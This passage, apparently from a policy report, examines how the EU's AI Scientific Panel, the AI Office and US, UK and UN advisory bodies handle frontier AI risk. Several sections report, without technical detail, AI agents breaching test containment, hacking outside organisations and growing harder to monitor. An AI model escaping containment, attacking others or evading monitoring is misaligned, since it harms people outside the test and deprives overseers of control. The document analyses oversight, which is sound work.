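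A yes-or-no vote can also hide a serious minority view. Suppose 25 members see a 30% chance that a model will enable a major attack, and the other 35 see a 2% chance. If members vote for an alert only when they think the danger is substantial, the alert fails by 25 votes to 35, even though the panel's average estimate is about 14%. Since an alert only prompts the AI Office to look into the matter, a 14% chance might be enough to justify one. The regulation allows the panel to add its own procedures for alerts, so members could agree in advance what probability they will treat as a reason to suspect a risk.

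Members who can't get 31 votes have other options. Twenty members can authorise a request for a company's documents, and three can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outside witnesses. The panel's secretariat must publish the hearing's conclusions and a list of participants, which could draw attention to a danger even if most of the panel remains unconvinced.

### What the AI Office must do with an alert

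The AI Office must evaluate every qualified alert and decide within two weeks whether to take measures. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks begin only when it receives the answer, so an official could delay the decision by requesting more information.

The AI Office can also close the alert without doing anything else. The regulation doesn't require the office to explain why, although the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents. Without an explanation, the panel can't tell whether its evidence was too weak or the office was busy with something else. The office could easily volunteer its reasons, and it would probably receive better alerts if it did.

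If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel's secretariat then consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. The experts therefore have some influence over which measures are taken, as well as over whether to act.

### From a question to a fine

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission its powers over the company, and Article 101 lets it impose fines. The Commission can use these powers without an alert, as it did in August 2026.

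| Step | What the law requires | What the authorities may decline to do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | The panel needs a majority and must give reasons, facts and a contact point | The panel may decide not to issue one |
| First response | The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert | It may close the alert |
| Request for information | The Commission must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline; the company must answer | It may ask nothing, or talk to the company informally first |
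| Evaluation of the model | The AI Office must consult the AI Board; the company must provide access | It may decide not to test the model |
| Corrective measures | The Commission needs serious concerns from an evaluation before it asks a company to reduce a systemic risk | It may ask for no changes, or accept binding promises from the company |
| Fine | The Commission must hear the company first and keep the fine proportionate | It may impose no fine |

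The authorities' duties in this table are almost entirely procedural. An alert guarantees the panel a decision, but no particular result.

An alert may still make an evaluation easier to justify. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if a company's answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert. An alert would therefore give the AI Office a good argument for testing a model straight away, without first showing that the company's answers were insufficient. The office can request access to the model through the company's programming interface or, if necessary, to the source code. The Commission may also appoint panel members to carry out the tests.

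Corrective measures requested under Article 93 can include withdrawing or recalling a model, and a company that ignores the request risks a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 7% maximum given in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* applies to prohibited uses of AI, not to the rules on general-purpose models.

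The same maximum fine applies to a false or incomplete answer to a request for information, so even this first step is fairly powerful. But the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which could be difficult if the company didn't know what its own agents had done.

### Who may read a company's documents

Panel members can't question a company directly. The member the secretariat has appointed as rapporteur for a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents if at least a third of the panel agrees. The rapporteur must show that the panel can't do the task without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to answer. If it finds the request justified, it "may" prepare a request to the company under the regulation, but it doesn't have to.

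Appointing a rapporteur could become an obstacle. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation doesn't clearly explain how they would get a rapporteur if the secretariat didn't appoint one. Without a rapporteur, they would have to rely on public evidence.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in total, may read the documents, for a limited time and after promising in writing to keep them secure. If the panel then voted on an alert based on the documents, at least 28 of the 31 members supporting it would have to trust colleagues' accounts of evidence they had not seen. Restricting access reduces the risk of a leak, which matters if the documents describe how to break into a company's systems. To make members less dependent on those accounts, the AI Office could approve a summary for the whole panel that includes the rapporteur's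 judgement of how strong the evidence is.

### The AI Board and the Advisory Forum

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the AI Act has three advisory bodies: the Scientific Panel, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps the Commission and national authorities apply the law consistently. The AI Office must inform the Board before acting on an alert and consult it before evaluating a model, but the Board can't veto either step. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Board, at its tenth meeting on 18 November, endorsed rules for electing its chair to a two-year term. Previously, the country holding the presidency of the EU Council led the Board's meetings. A chair with a two-year term should find it easier to follow a case that lasts longer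 than one presidency.

The Advisory Forum, which represents stakeholders, has no formal part in the alert procedure. The AI Office briefed the Forum on enforcement at its meeting on 16 November, where members also discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, attended the Forum and Board meetings to discuss how the three bodies could work together. Such coordination may prevent some duplicated work on AI agents, which are also central to the panel's work on loss of control.

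### A panel that arrived late

According to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts for a year while it waited for its full powers. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so alerts could have covered at most two months of that year.

The delay mattered because governments were worried about the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to find and exploit software flaws. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, while the British AI Security Institute had already tested it. A panel could have given the Commission an independent opinion on how serious the risk was, but it could not have forced Anthropic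 to give the EU access, since the AI Office had no power to demand it before August.

The AI Office also needed the expertise. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The panel's 60 members are valuable because they know things that the staff don't, such as how a particular kind of test can fail. They don't add much labour. If each gave two days a month, together they would do about as much work as six or seven full-time officials.

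### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but MLex was already reporting them on 26 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

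TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as later saying that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Based on her figures, Mondaq appears to have mistaken the total of more than 30 companies for the number in the copyright group.

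The Commission also sent companies guidance on how outside experts should evaluate their models. The panel advises on evaluation methods as one of its tasks, and it had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. Its members may have helped with the guidance, but Virkkunen didn't credit them.

All the companies replied, as they were required to. In Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists that the AI Office was still analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. She didn't disclose what the companies had written, so outsiders can't judge the quality of the responses.

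### The October meeting and the questions that followed

Virkkunen called the panel to a special meeting on 9 October. The European Commission lists three subjects:

- Recent incidents of loss of control.
- Monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.
- Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop more capable AI systems.

In her opening speech, Virkkunen mentioned incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

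On 6 November, four weeks after the meeting, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic the requests that the panel had contributed questions to. It asked about containment breaches, which models were responsible, the effects on the EU and the companies' response. According to an article in Rapporteur that Uuk summarises, it also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

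Virkkunen said the Commission made the new requests because it lacked a full picture. Companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had sometimes learned of others from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This is consistent with Commission officials' statement in July that both companies had told them about that month's incidents before making them public, since other incidents may have come to light later.

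She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. That is a serious problem for a regulator that relies on asking companies questions. OpenAI can honestly report every containment breach it knows about and still leave out the ones its monitoring missed. Panel members could help by asking how the monitoring works, how much of the agents' activity it covers, and how often staff have deliberately tested it. The answers would show whether a low number of reported incidents is reassuring.

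It is less clear why only two companies received the follow-up questions. Virkkunen acknowledged in November that other companies had also had incidents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents were probably the best documented, but the two companies had also disclosed a good deal voluntarily. If the Commission had sent the same questions to all ten or so companies with the most advanced models, the panel could have compared their answers and might have learned whether the companies that had disclosed the least had the most to report.

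The panel next met on 23 November. According to the European Commission, the AI Office told members about its "first enforcement actions" and where it needed scientific advice. The Commission's announcement didn't list the actions, but the only publicly known ones were the requests of August and November. The Commission had not announced any model evaluations, corrective measures or fines. In 2026, it apparently used "enforcement" to mean asking questions that companies were legally obliged to answer.

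Some news reports went further. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating the two companies, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. But in Lisbon almost four weeks later, Virkkunen was still saying that investigations could follow the requests. The reports may have used "investigation" in the everyday sense of any official attempt to find out what happened.

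By the November meeting, almost a quarter of the members' two-year term had passed, and they were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is slow for a field where companies release new models every few months, though a panel that has to advise on an emergency in its fifth month will have less time for its long-term plans.

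### Whether the law covers a model in testing

The incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. On a strict reading, an AI lab can run an experiment very badly without breaking the Act, although laws against hacking or negligence may still apply.

A Commission official told journalists that the Act doesn't apply during testing but starts to apply if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market. In the official's view, this is what happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico writes that such a broad reading could lead to the first court cases between the Commission and the companies.

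Both readings have merit. Lawmakers wanted researchers to be free to experiment, and a company can't easily follow rules that apply only once something goes wrong. But an exemption for tests makes little sense when the model is attacking somebody who never agreed to take part. The companies' position is also weaker if the model was already on the market when they tested it. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and so promised to report serious incidents and correct their causes. Refusing to answer on legal grounds would therefore be awkward for them.

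Panel members can't settle a legal dispute, but they can help establish the facts it depends on. This is partly why the question about effects on the EU matters. If an escaped agent used servers in Germany to attack a company in Australia, for example, the Commission would need technical experts to tell it what had happened in Germany. Lawyers could then argue whether that counted as an effect on the EU market.

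The dispute also affects qualified alerts. Suppose the panel learned of a dangerous model that a company was still using only internally. Members could reasonably suspect a risk to the EU, but the company might argue that the AI Office had no authority over the model yet. The panel could still warn the AI Office, which might talk to the company informally, but the later steps would be open to challenge in court.

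### What the panel changed

The questions that the panel contributed to the November requests are its only documented effect on enforcement so far.

The AI Office would probably have sent follow-up requests anyway. Officials were already considering a more formal response in July, over two months before the special meeting. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office also judged that the documents both companies had voluntarily provided were insufficient. Any competent official would then have asked how many incidents there were and what the companies had done about them.

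The Commission credits the panel only with questions that it contributed after 9 October. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office followed the experts' advice when it sent requests about security, evaluation and monitoring, but those were the subjects of the August requests. The article probably combined the two rounds.

The question about monitorability is the most likely sign of the panel's influence. It is more technical than the others, and monitorability was one of the subjects of the special meeting. The evidence is still weak. Virkkunen had called the meeting, so the Commission may have been interested in monitorability before the experts discussed it.

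The experts may have improved the wording of questions that the AI Office would have asked anyway. Better wording could matter a good deal, because a company can answer "Do you monitor your agents?" with a simple yes. The company would find it much harder to be vague if asked how many alarms its monitoring raised in June, how many of them a person reviewed, and how long it took to stop the agents.

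A qualified alert would have had a clearer effect, but perhaps not a better one. If 31 members had voted for a complete alert on 9 October, the AI Office would have had to make a decision by 23 October, two weeks before it sent its new questions. It might have sent much the same questions or gone straight to an evaluation. But members would have had to spend part of a single meeting agreeing on the wording of an accusation against a named company. Two of the three subjects, monitorability and self-improvement, also concern the whole industry and don't fit easily into an alert about one model.

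An alert is most useful when the AI Office doesn't know about a danger or is reluctant to act, and neither was true of the Hugging Face breach. The lack of an alert therefore doesn't show that the panel is timid or that its members weren't worried. The panel will face a harder test when its members are worried about a model that the AI Office considers safe.

The panel's closeness to the AI Office could make that test harder. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes a Commission announcement that the AI Office had named the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate to a lead scientific post. The panel's list of members also includes an Alessandro Abate, presumably the same person. An expert who works with both groups can make sure officials understand the panel's advice. But he might find it awkward to vote for an alert that implied the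 AI Office had missed something. The rules on members' independence are mainly about AI companies.

### What confidentiality hides

The secretariat must publish most of the panel's opinions, but the regulation's list of documents for publication doesn't include qualified alerts. The Commission's accounts of the October and November meetings don't mention any alert, but the panel could have sent one without the public knowing. Requests for companies' documents could also have been made without the public knowing, because the AI Office has to report them to the AI Board but not to the public.

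There are good reasons to keep much of this secret. A detailed description of how an agent escaped could help others repeat the attack. A company is also likely to tell a regulator more if it expects its answers to stay confidential. And if a qualified alert turned out to be wrong, publishing it immediately could badly damage an innocent company.

Secrecy also keeps information from other advisory bodies. Bengio cannot share confidential information he learns in Brussels about a breach, even if the UN panel he co-chairs is writing about the same breach. That panel would have to wait for the company or the Commission to publish the information.

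The AI Act requires the Advisory Forum to publish an annual report on its activities, but the panel's regulation has no similar requirement. The panel could still publish one without revealing trade secrets, giving the number of alerts it had sent, how many the AI Office had closed, and how many requests for documents it had refused.

The Commission could also publish the questions it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, once the companies have answered, and mark the ones that came from the panel. It might have to withhold a few that reveal an unfixed security flaw. Researchers could then compare the panel's questions with the AI Office's, and other regulators could put the best ones to companies in their own countries.

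Uuk's newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, describes an open letter signed by several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about matters such as training compute and test results, because the strictest rules depend largely on what companies declare about themselves. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with its other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories favour strict regulation, but their argument for verification holds even if most companies are honest, because a company can make honest mistakes about its own agents.

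## How advice reaches policy in the United States, the United Kingdom and the United Nations

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the United Nations, no law obliges anyone to act on expert advice about AI. Advisers there can influence policy only if someone with power reads their advice and wants to use it. In Brussels, by contrast, thirty-one experts can make the EU's AI Office take a decision within two weeks.

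### The American law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups of outsiders that advise the US president or a federal agency. Congress passed it because agencies had set up so many committees that nobody knew their total cost, and because it feared that companies were using the committees to get privileged access to officials.

Before a US federal advisory committee can meet, the agency it advises must file a charter that states the committee's purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. Its members must be "fairly balanced" between points of view. The agency announces each meeting in advance, anyone may attend, and the public can read the minutes and papers. Officials can close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets, but they must give their reasons in writing. A federal employee approves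 the agenda, attends every meeting and can end it. The committee expires after two years unless the agency renews it or Congress has set a different term.

These rules make it harder for an agency to consult one industry in secret. They are less effective for frontier AI because much of the useful evidence is confidential, which would often give officials grounds to close the meeting. The Act also sets no test for balance, and some courts have refused to enforce the balance requirement at all.

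Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, when a committee that advises the president issues a public report, the president or his delegate must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about the recommendations, or why he proposes to do nothing. A few sentences of disagreement would probably satisfy this requirement. It doesn't apply to committees that advise only a cabinet secretary.

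The Act also has large gaps. It doesn't cover a group made up entirely of federal employees, or a meeting where officials ask outsiders for their individual opinions rather than a group view. A president can therefore invite five chief executives to dinner, ask each how dangerous AI is, and base a policy on their answers without filing a charter or keeping minutes.

### An American commission and an American board

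Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

The commission wrote many of its proposals as draft legislation, so a congressional aide could paste one into a bill without spending weeks working out which law to amend and how. It published recommendations throughout 2020, in time for the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for six decades. The bill for 2021 included several of them. For example, it put the Pentagon's joint AI centre under the deputy secretary of defense and set up a task force to plan a shared national resource of computing power and data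 for researchers. Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, but Congress overrode the veto.

Other proposals failed. In its final report of March 2021, the commission asked for a digital service academy to train civil servants, and for non-defence spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Congress did not found the academy or come close to that sum. Supplying draft legislative text saves congressional aides time, but it does not secure funding for a proposal.

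The successful proposals had advantages besides the drafting. The committee leaders whose bills included them had chosen most of the commissioners. Universities were also lobbying for the research resource, and both parties were worried about China.

At first the commission met mostly in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Advisory Committee Act applied, so the commission had to open its meetings. By then it had existed for almost two years and had sent Congress some of its recommendations.

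The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board had equally prominent members but lasted only about nine months. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden ordered the department to create the board under a law that lets the secretary exempt it from the Advisory Committee Act. In April 2024 the secretary announced the members, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. In November the department published voluntary guidance, written with the board's help, on how AI developers, cloud companies and the operators of power grids and other infrastructure should divide responsibility for safety.

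On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, he revoked Biden's order and the department dismissed all members of its advisory committees. The dismissals also stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board partway through its investigation of Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

A president can create an advisory body by executive order within months, but the next president can end it in a day. The commission was established by statute, so it continued through the change of president in January 2021. It also had a fixed end date and focused on laws that would outlast it, whereas the board gave guidance to companies that were free to ignore it. Two bodies are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but anyone setting up an advisory body who expects a change of government should probably ask for a statute.

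### Who advises the American government in late 2026

Much of the technical advice now comes from inside the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency NIST, tests models before release under agreements with five developers. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

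Those results may not reach the officials who need them. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the order rules out any licence requirement. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and they only consult NIST. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the order doesn't specify what officials should do with the 30 days besides deciding whether a model is covered, and it is unclear whether CAISI's tests will feed into the process. The Treasury could therefore make a decision about a model without seeing the results of CAISI's tests on it.

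There is also a general-purpose committee, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump re-established in January 2025. Because it advises the president, he would have to send Congress a response to the recommendations in its public reports, including any on AI.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which could add a new source of advice. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

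An outside auditor could learn far more about a company than any committee that meets four times a year. But companies normally hire their own auditors. American law requires listed companies to publish their financial auditor's opinion, so investors can use it. The accord has no such law behind it, so the government can use an AI auditor's findings only if the company agrees to share them. The value of an audit will also depend heavily on who picks the auditor, because a company that can replace a critical auditor will be tempted to do so.

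On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). If the force consists only of officials, the Advisory Committee Act won't apply to it. If outsiders join, it may need a charter and open meetings, although the Act lets Clayton, as director of national intelligence, exempt his office's committees on security grounds. His appointment makes clear that he is responsible for the subject, but it doesn't disclose whose advice he takes.

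### How British findings reach ministers

The British route is shorter because the testers work for the government. Ministers set up the AI Security Institute inside the technology department, so its staff can brief ministers privately, including about models that the public can't use yet. The institute grew out of a task force whose chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

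No statute created the institute, and no law requires ministers to ask for its findings, reply to them or publish them. The arrangement depends on ministers being interested, and they have been. The clearest example of a finding that quickly led to action is the letter to business leaders after the institute's tests of Mythos, though a letter is a modest step that needs no vote and costs almost nothing.

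At an international meeting on AI that President Macron called on 9 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to make the institute's expertise available to other countries, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). He also intended to make AI a main topic of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The institute's closeness to ministers has a drawback, because the ministers who receive its findings can also change what it studies. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The institute's staff are civil servants, who generally can't object in public as an outside panel could have. Outsiders also can't compare what the institute tells ministers in private with what it publishes, so they can't tell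 how often ministers ignore its advice.

Experts can also influence policy through Parliament. Select committees take evidence from specialists, then make recommendations in the committee's own name. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. By convention the government replies to such a report within two months, but nobody can enforce this, and the reply may simply "note" a recommendation.

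The committee was asking for something the government had promised in the King's Speech of July 2024, which included a plan to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. Ministers then repeatedly delayed it, and a government update on AI published a week before the committee's report listed no such bill. The prime minister's proposals on 9 November, five days before the two months ran out, were about international standards. A meeting with foreign leaders isn't the place to announce a domestic bill, so the absence of one from those proposals is only weak evidence that the government had decided against it.

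A bill would matter to the institute as well as to human rights lawyers. The institute now tests models with the companies' permission and passes its findings to ministers, who have few powers over those companies. Its findings would be much more useful if a regulator could demand access and order changes.

### From the UN panel's July report to Geneva

UN Secretary-General Guterres publicly promoted the UN panel's report. He said on 1 July that it was going to every government that morning and that his message to them was "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

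The co-chairs would not say what governments should do. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before their release. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Ressa answered that the "prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where states would receive the report at the Global Dialogue. Another reporter asked what the panel would do if governments and companies ignored it. Speaking for herself and not as co-chair, Ressa said this was why the panel was talking to journalists, who could take the facts to citizens.

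The Dialogue, held on 6 and 7 July, gave the scientific report an unusually large audience for its first week. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, gives higher figures of more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

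The panel presented its findings in plenary, but most speakers raised their own priorities. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD (2026). He also proposed a child safety pledge, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable electricity for all AI data centres by 2030. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, spoke about sexual deepfakes.

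The European Union came closest to endorsing the panel's role. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the statement he delivered for the EU, calls the meeting the first at which all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss AI governance. The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

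Other governments mainly wanted access to the technology. The EJIL: Talk! analysis of their statements found that universal access was the only recurring theme that might lead to commitments. It found no mention of human rights in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. The statements also contained little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace and security.

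The panel's report probably did not change governments' priorities. The UN had spent the previous six months consulting governments and others, and had received over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments said much the same in Geneva. Delegations had only five days between the report and the meeting, barely enough to read a long scientific report, let alone get a new position approved at home. Organisers who want a report to influence what ministers say should publish it at least a month or two before the meeting.

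The Co-Chairs' Summary, published after the meeting, records the main discussions and "emerging areas of convergence", such as closing the AI gap between countries and protecting children. In UN practice, such a summary is the chairs' own document, and governments neither have to agree with it nor are bound by it. Xinhua wrote that the Dialogue itself "has called for" a global AI governance system, which could give readers a different impression.

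Some evidence suggests a less direct influence. At a private discussion on 23 July, several participants told Tanner and colleagues that the panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Participants also thought international forums were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of the panel's report and the International AI Safety Report. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. These opinions were anonymous and came from people who work on AI governance, who may overrate reports on the subject. Still, influencing which subjects diplomats discuss is roughly the effect one would expect from a body that can't make recommendations.

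The panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Unless states extend the Dialogue, the panel will have no dedicated meeting at which to present its later reports.

### Three announcements on 21 September

The panel's second publication, a brief on the Hugging Face breach, drew more response than its first. On the day it came out, Guterres issued a statement of support and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further, dpa-AFX reported. He also welcomed a declaration on frontier AI that Finland and Norway had launched that day.

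Guterres's support for the brief is the only reaction that the brief clearly caused. It is also the least surprising, since he recommended the panel's members to the General Assembly and a statement commits no government to anything. His statement did present the panel's findings and a political proposal to diplomats together, but that does not show that one led to the other.

The declaration, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

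- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

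The declaration's 22 signatories represent 20 countries, because two of them are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Many reports, including dpa-AFX's, incorrectly describe it as a declaration by 22 countries.

The miscount matters less than the absence of the United States, China, Britain and France from the signatories at the launch. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the declaration isn't binding, creates no agency and doesn't define any threshold. The United States and China, where most frontier models come from, would therefore have to be persuaded later, when states started to negotiate the details.

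Its sponsors seemed to know this. President Stubb of Finland told Politico that he would personally prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to keep options open so that nobody rejected the idea just because of the UN's name. Prime Minister Støre of Norway hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take it up. Both remarks appear in DCNews's *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian account of Politico's report.

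### Whether the brief led to the declaration

The two texts have much in common. The declaration says that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, which is nearly the opposite of the brief's definition of loss of control. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one member mentioned incident reporting and independent scrutiny as practices to borrow from aviation and medicine, and the declaration calls for both. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is close to proposing an international institution.

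The timing makes it very unlikely that the brief directly influenced the leaders' text. Twenty-two leaders don't agree on a text within hours, so their offices must have negotiated it before the panel published the brief, probably over several weeks. Some officials might have seen a draft, but there is no evidence that they did.

The declaration also gives its own reasons, citing warnings from "leading scientists and executives" and AI systems that got around testing safeguards. It does not list the panel as a reason. The Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), mentions recent warnings by researchers and by the heads of the largest American AI companies, and adds that Guterres had called uncontrolled AI one of three existential risks to humanity. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that in the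 preceding weeks OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, and several technology leaders had called for AI development to slow down.

The breach and the UN calendar explain the coincidence well enough. Both texts were responses to the same incidents, and both were meant to appear while world leaders were in New York. If the panel had never written its brief, the declaration would probably have come out on the same day with the same words.

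The July report had more time to influence the drafters, and one passage in the declaration may reflect it. The panel had found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and the declaration asks for every region to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". But developing countries had been asking for this kind of help since long before July. Finland and Norway could help answer the question by publishing their first draft with its date. The case for the panel's influence would be stronger if the passage appeared only after 1 July.

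### The Security Council and the American refusal

Altman, Amodei and Bengio spoke at a Security Council session on AI that France convened on 23 September. Altman and Amodei said that no state or company could manage the risks alone, and both supported international safeguards, according to a report by the Spanish agency EFE in El Cronista.

The Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, which neither the Global Dialogue nor the panel can do. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, can veto a resolution. The session gave the companies and the scientists a prominent audience. EFE describes the session as a set of statements and mentions no resolution.

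The brief probably did not prompt this meeting either, since France needed more than two days to arrange for the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear. It may have influenced what people said there, because delegates could compare the companies' account of the breach with an independent one, and one of the brief's authors attended. Comparing the delegates' speeches closely with the brief would show whether they used it.

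Two days after the session, experts, legislators and campaigners at a conference in New York called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms. The speakers included Nicolas Moës and Adam Gleave, who both sit on the EU's Scientific Panel. Like Bengio at the Security Council, they weren't speaking for their panel. A minister who hears such proposals should ask whether they come from the panel or only from its members.

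Trump used his speech to the General Assembly that week to reject any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI. The American position was older than the brief and the declaration. In February 2026, more than four months before the panel's first report, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI at the summit in India, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026). The United States also voted that month against appointing the panel's members.

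The advice therefore neither caused the refusal nor changed it. Better evidence might not have changed the administration's position, since it objected mainly to the UN having a role. It was willing to discuss AI risks elsewhere. According to The Straits Times, senior American and Chinese officials had pledged on 20 September to hold further talks on AI safety. In November, the US Treasury secretary attended Macron's meeting.

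### The Paris meeting in November

The meeting on 9 November ended with a declaration, the Paris Call, that commits its signatories to more than anything agreed in New York. Participants included leaders of eight countries, five of which had supported the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, and executives from seven companies. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), governments, developers and researchers promised to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the network of national AI institutes. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to set up ways of interrupting those models. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and planned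 confidential channels for whistleblowers.

A public repository would help any advisory panel, because panel members could compare tests across companies without negotiating for each result. But the French announcement contains no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews notes. The companies can also influence what counts as sensitive.

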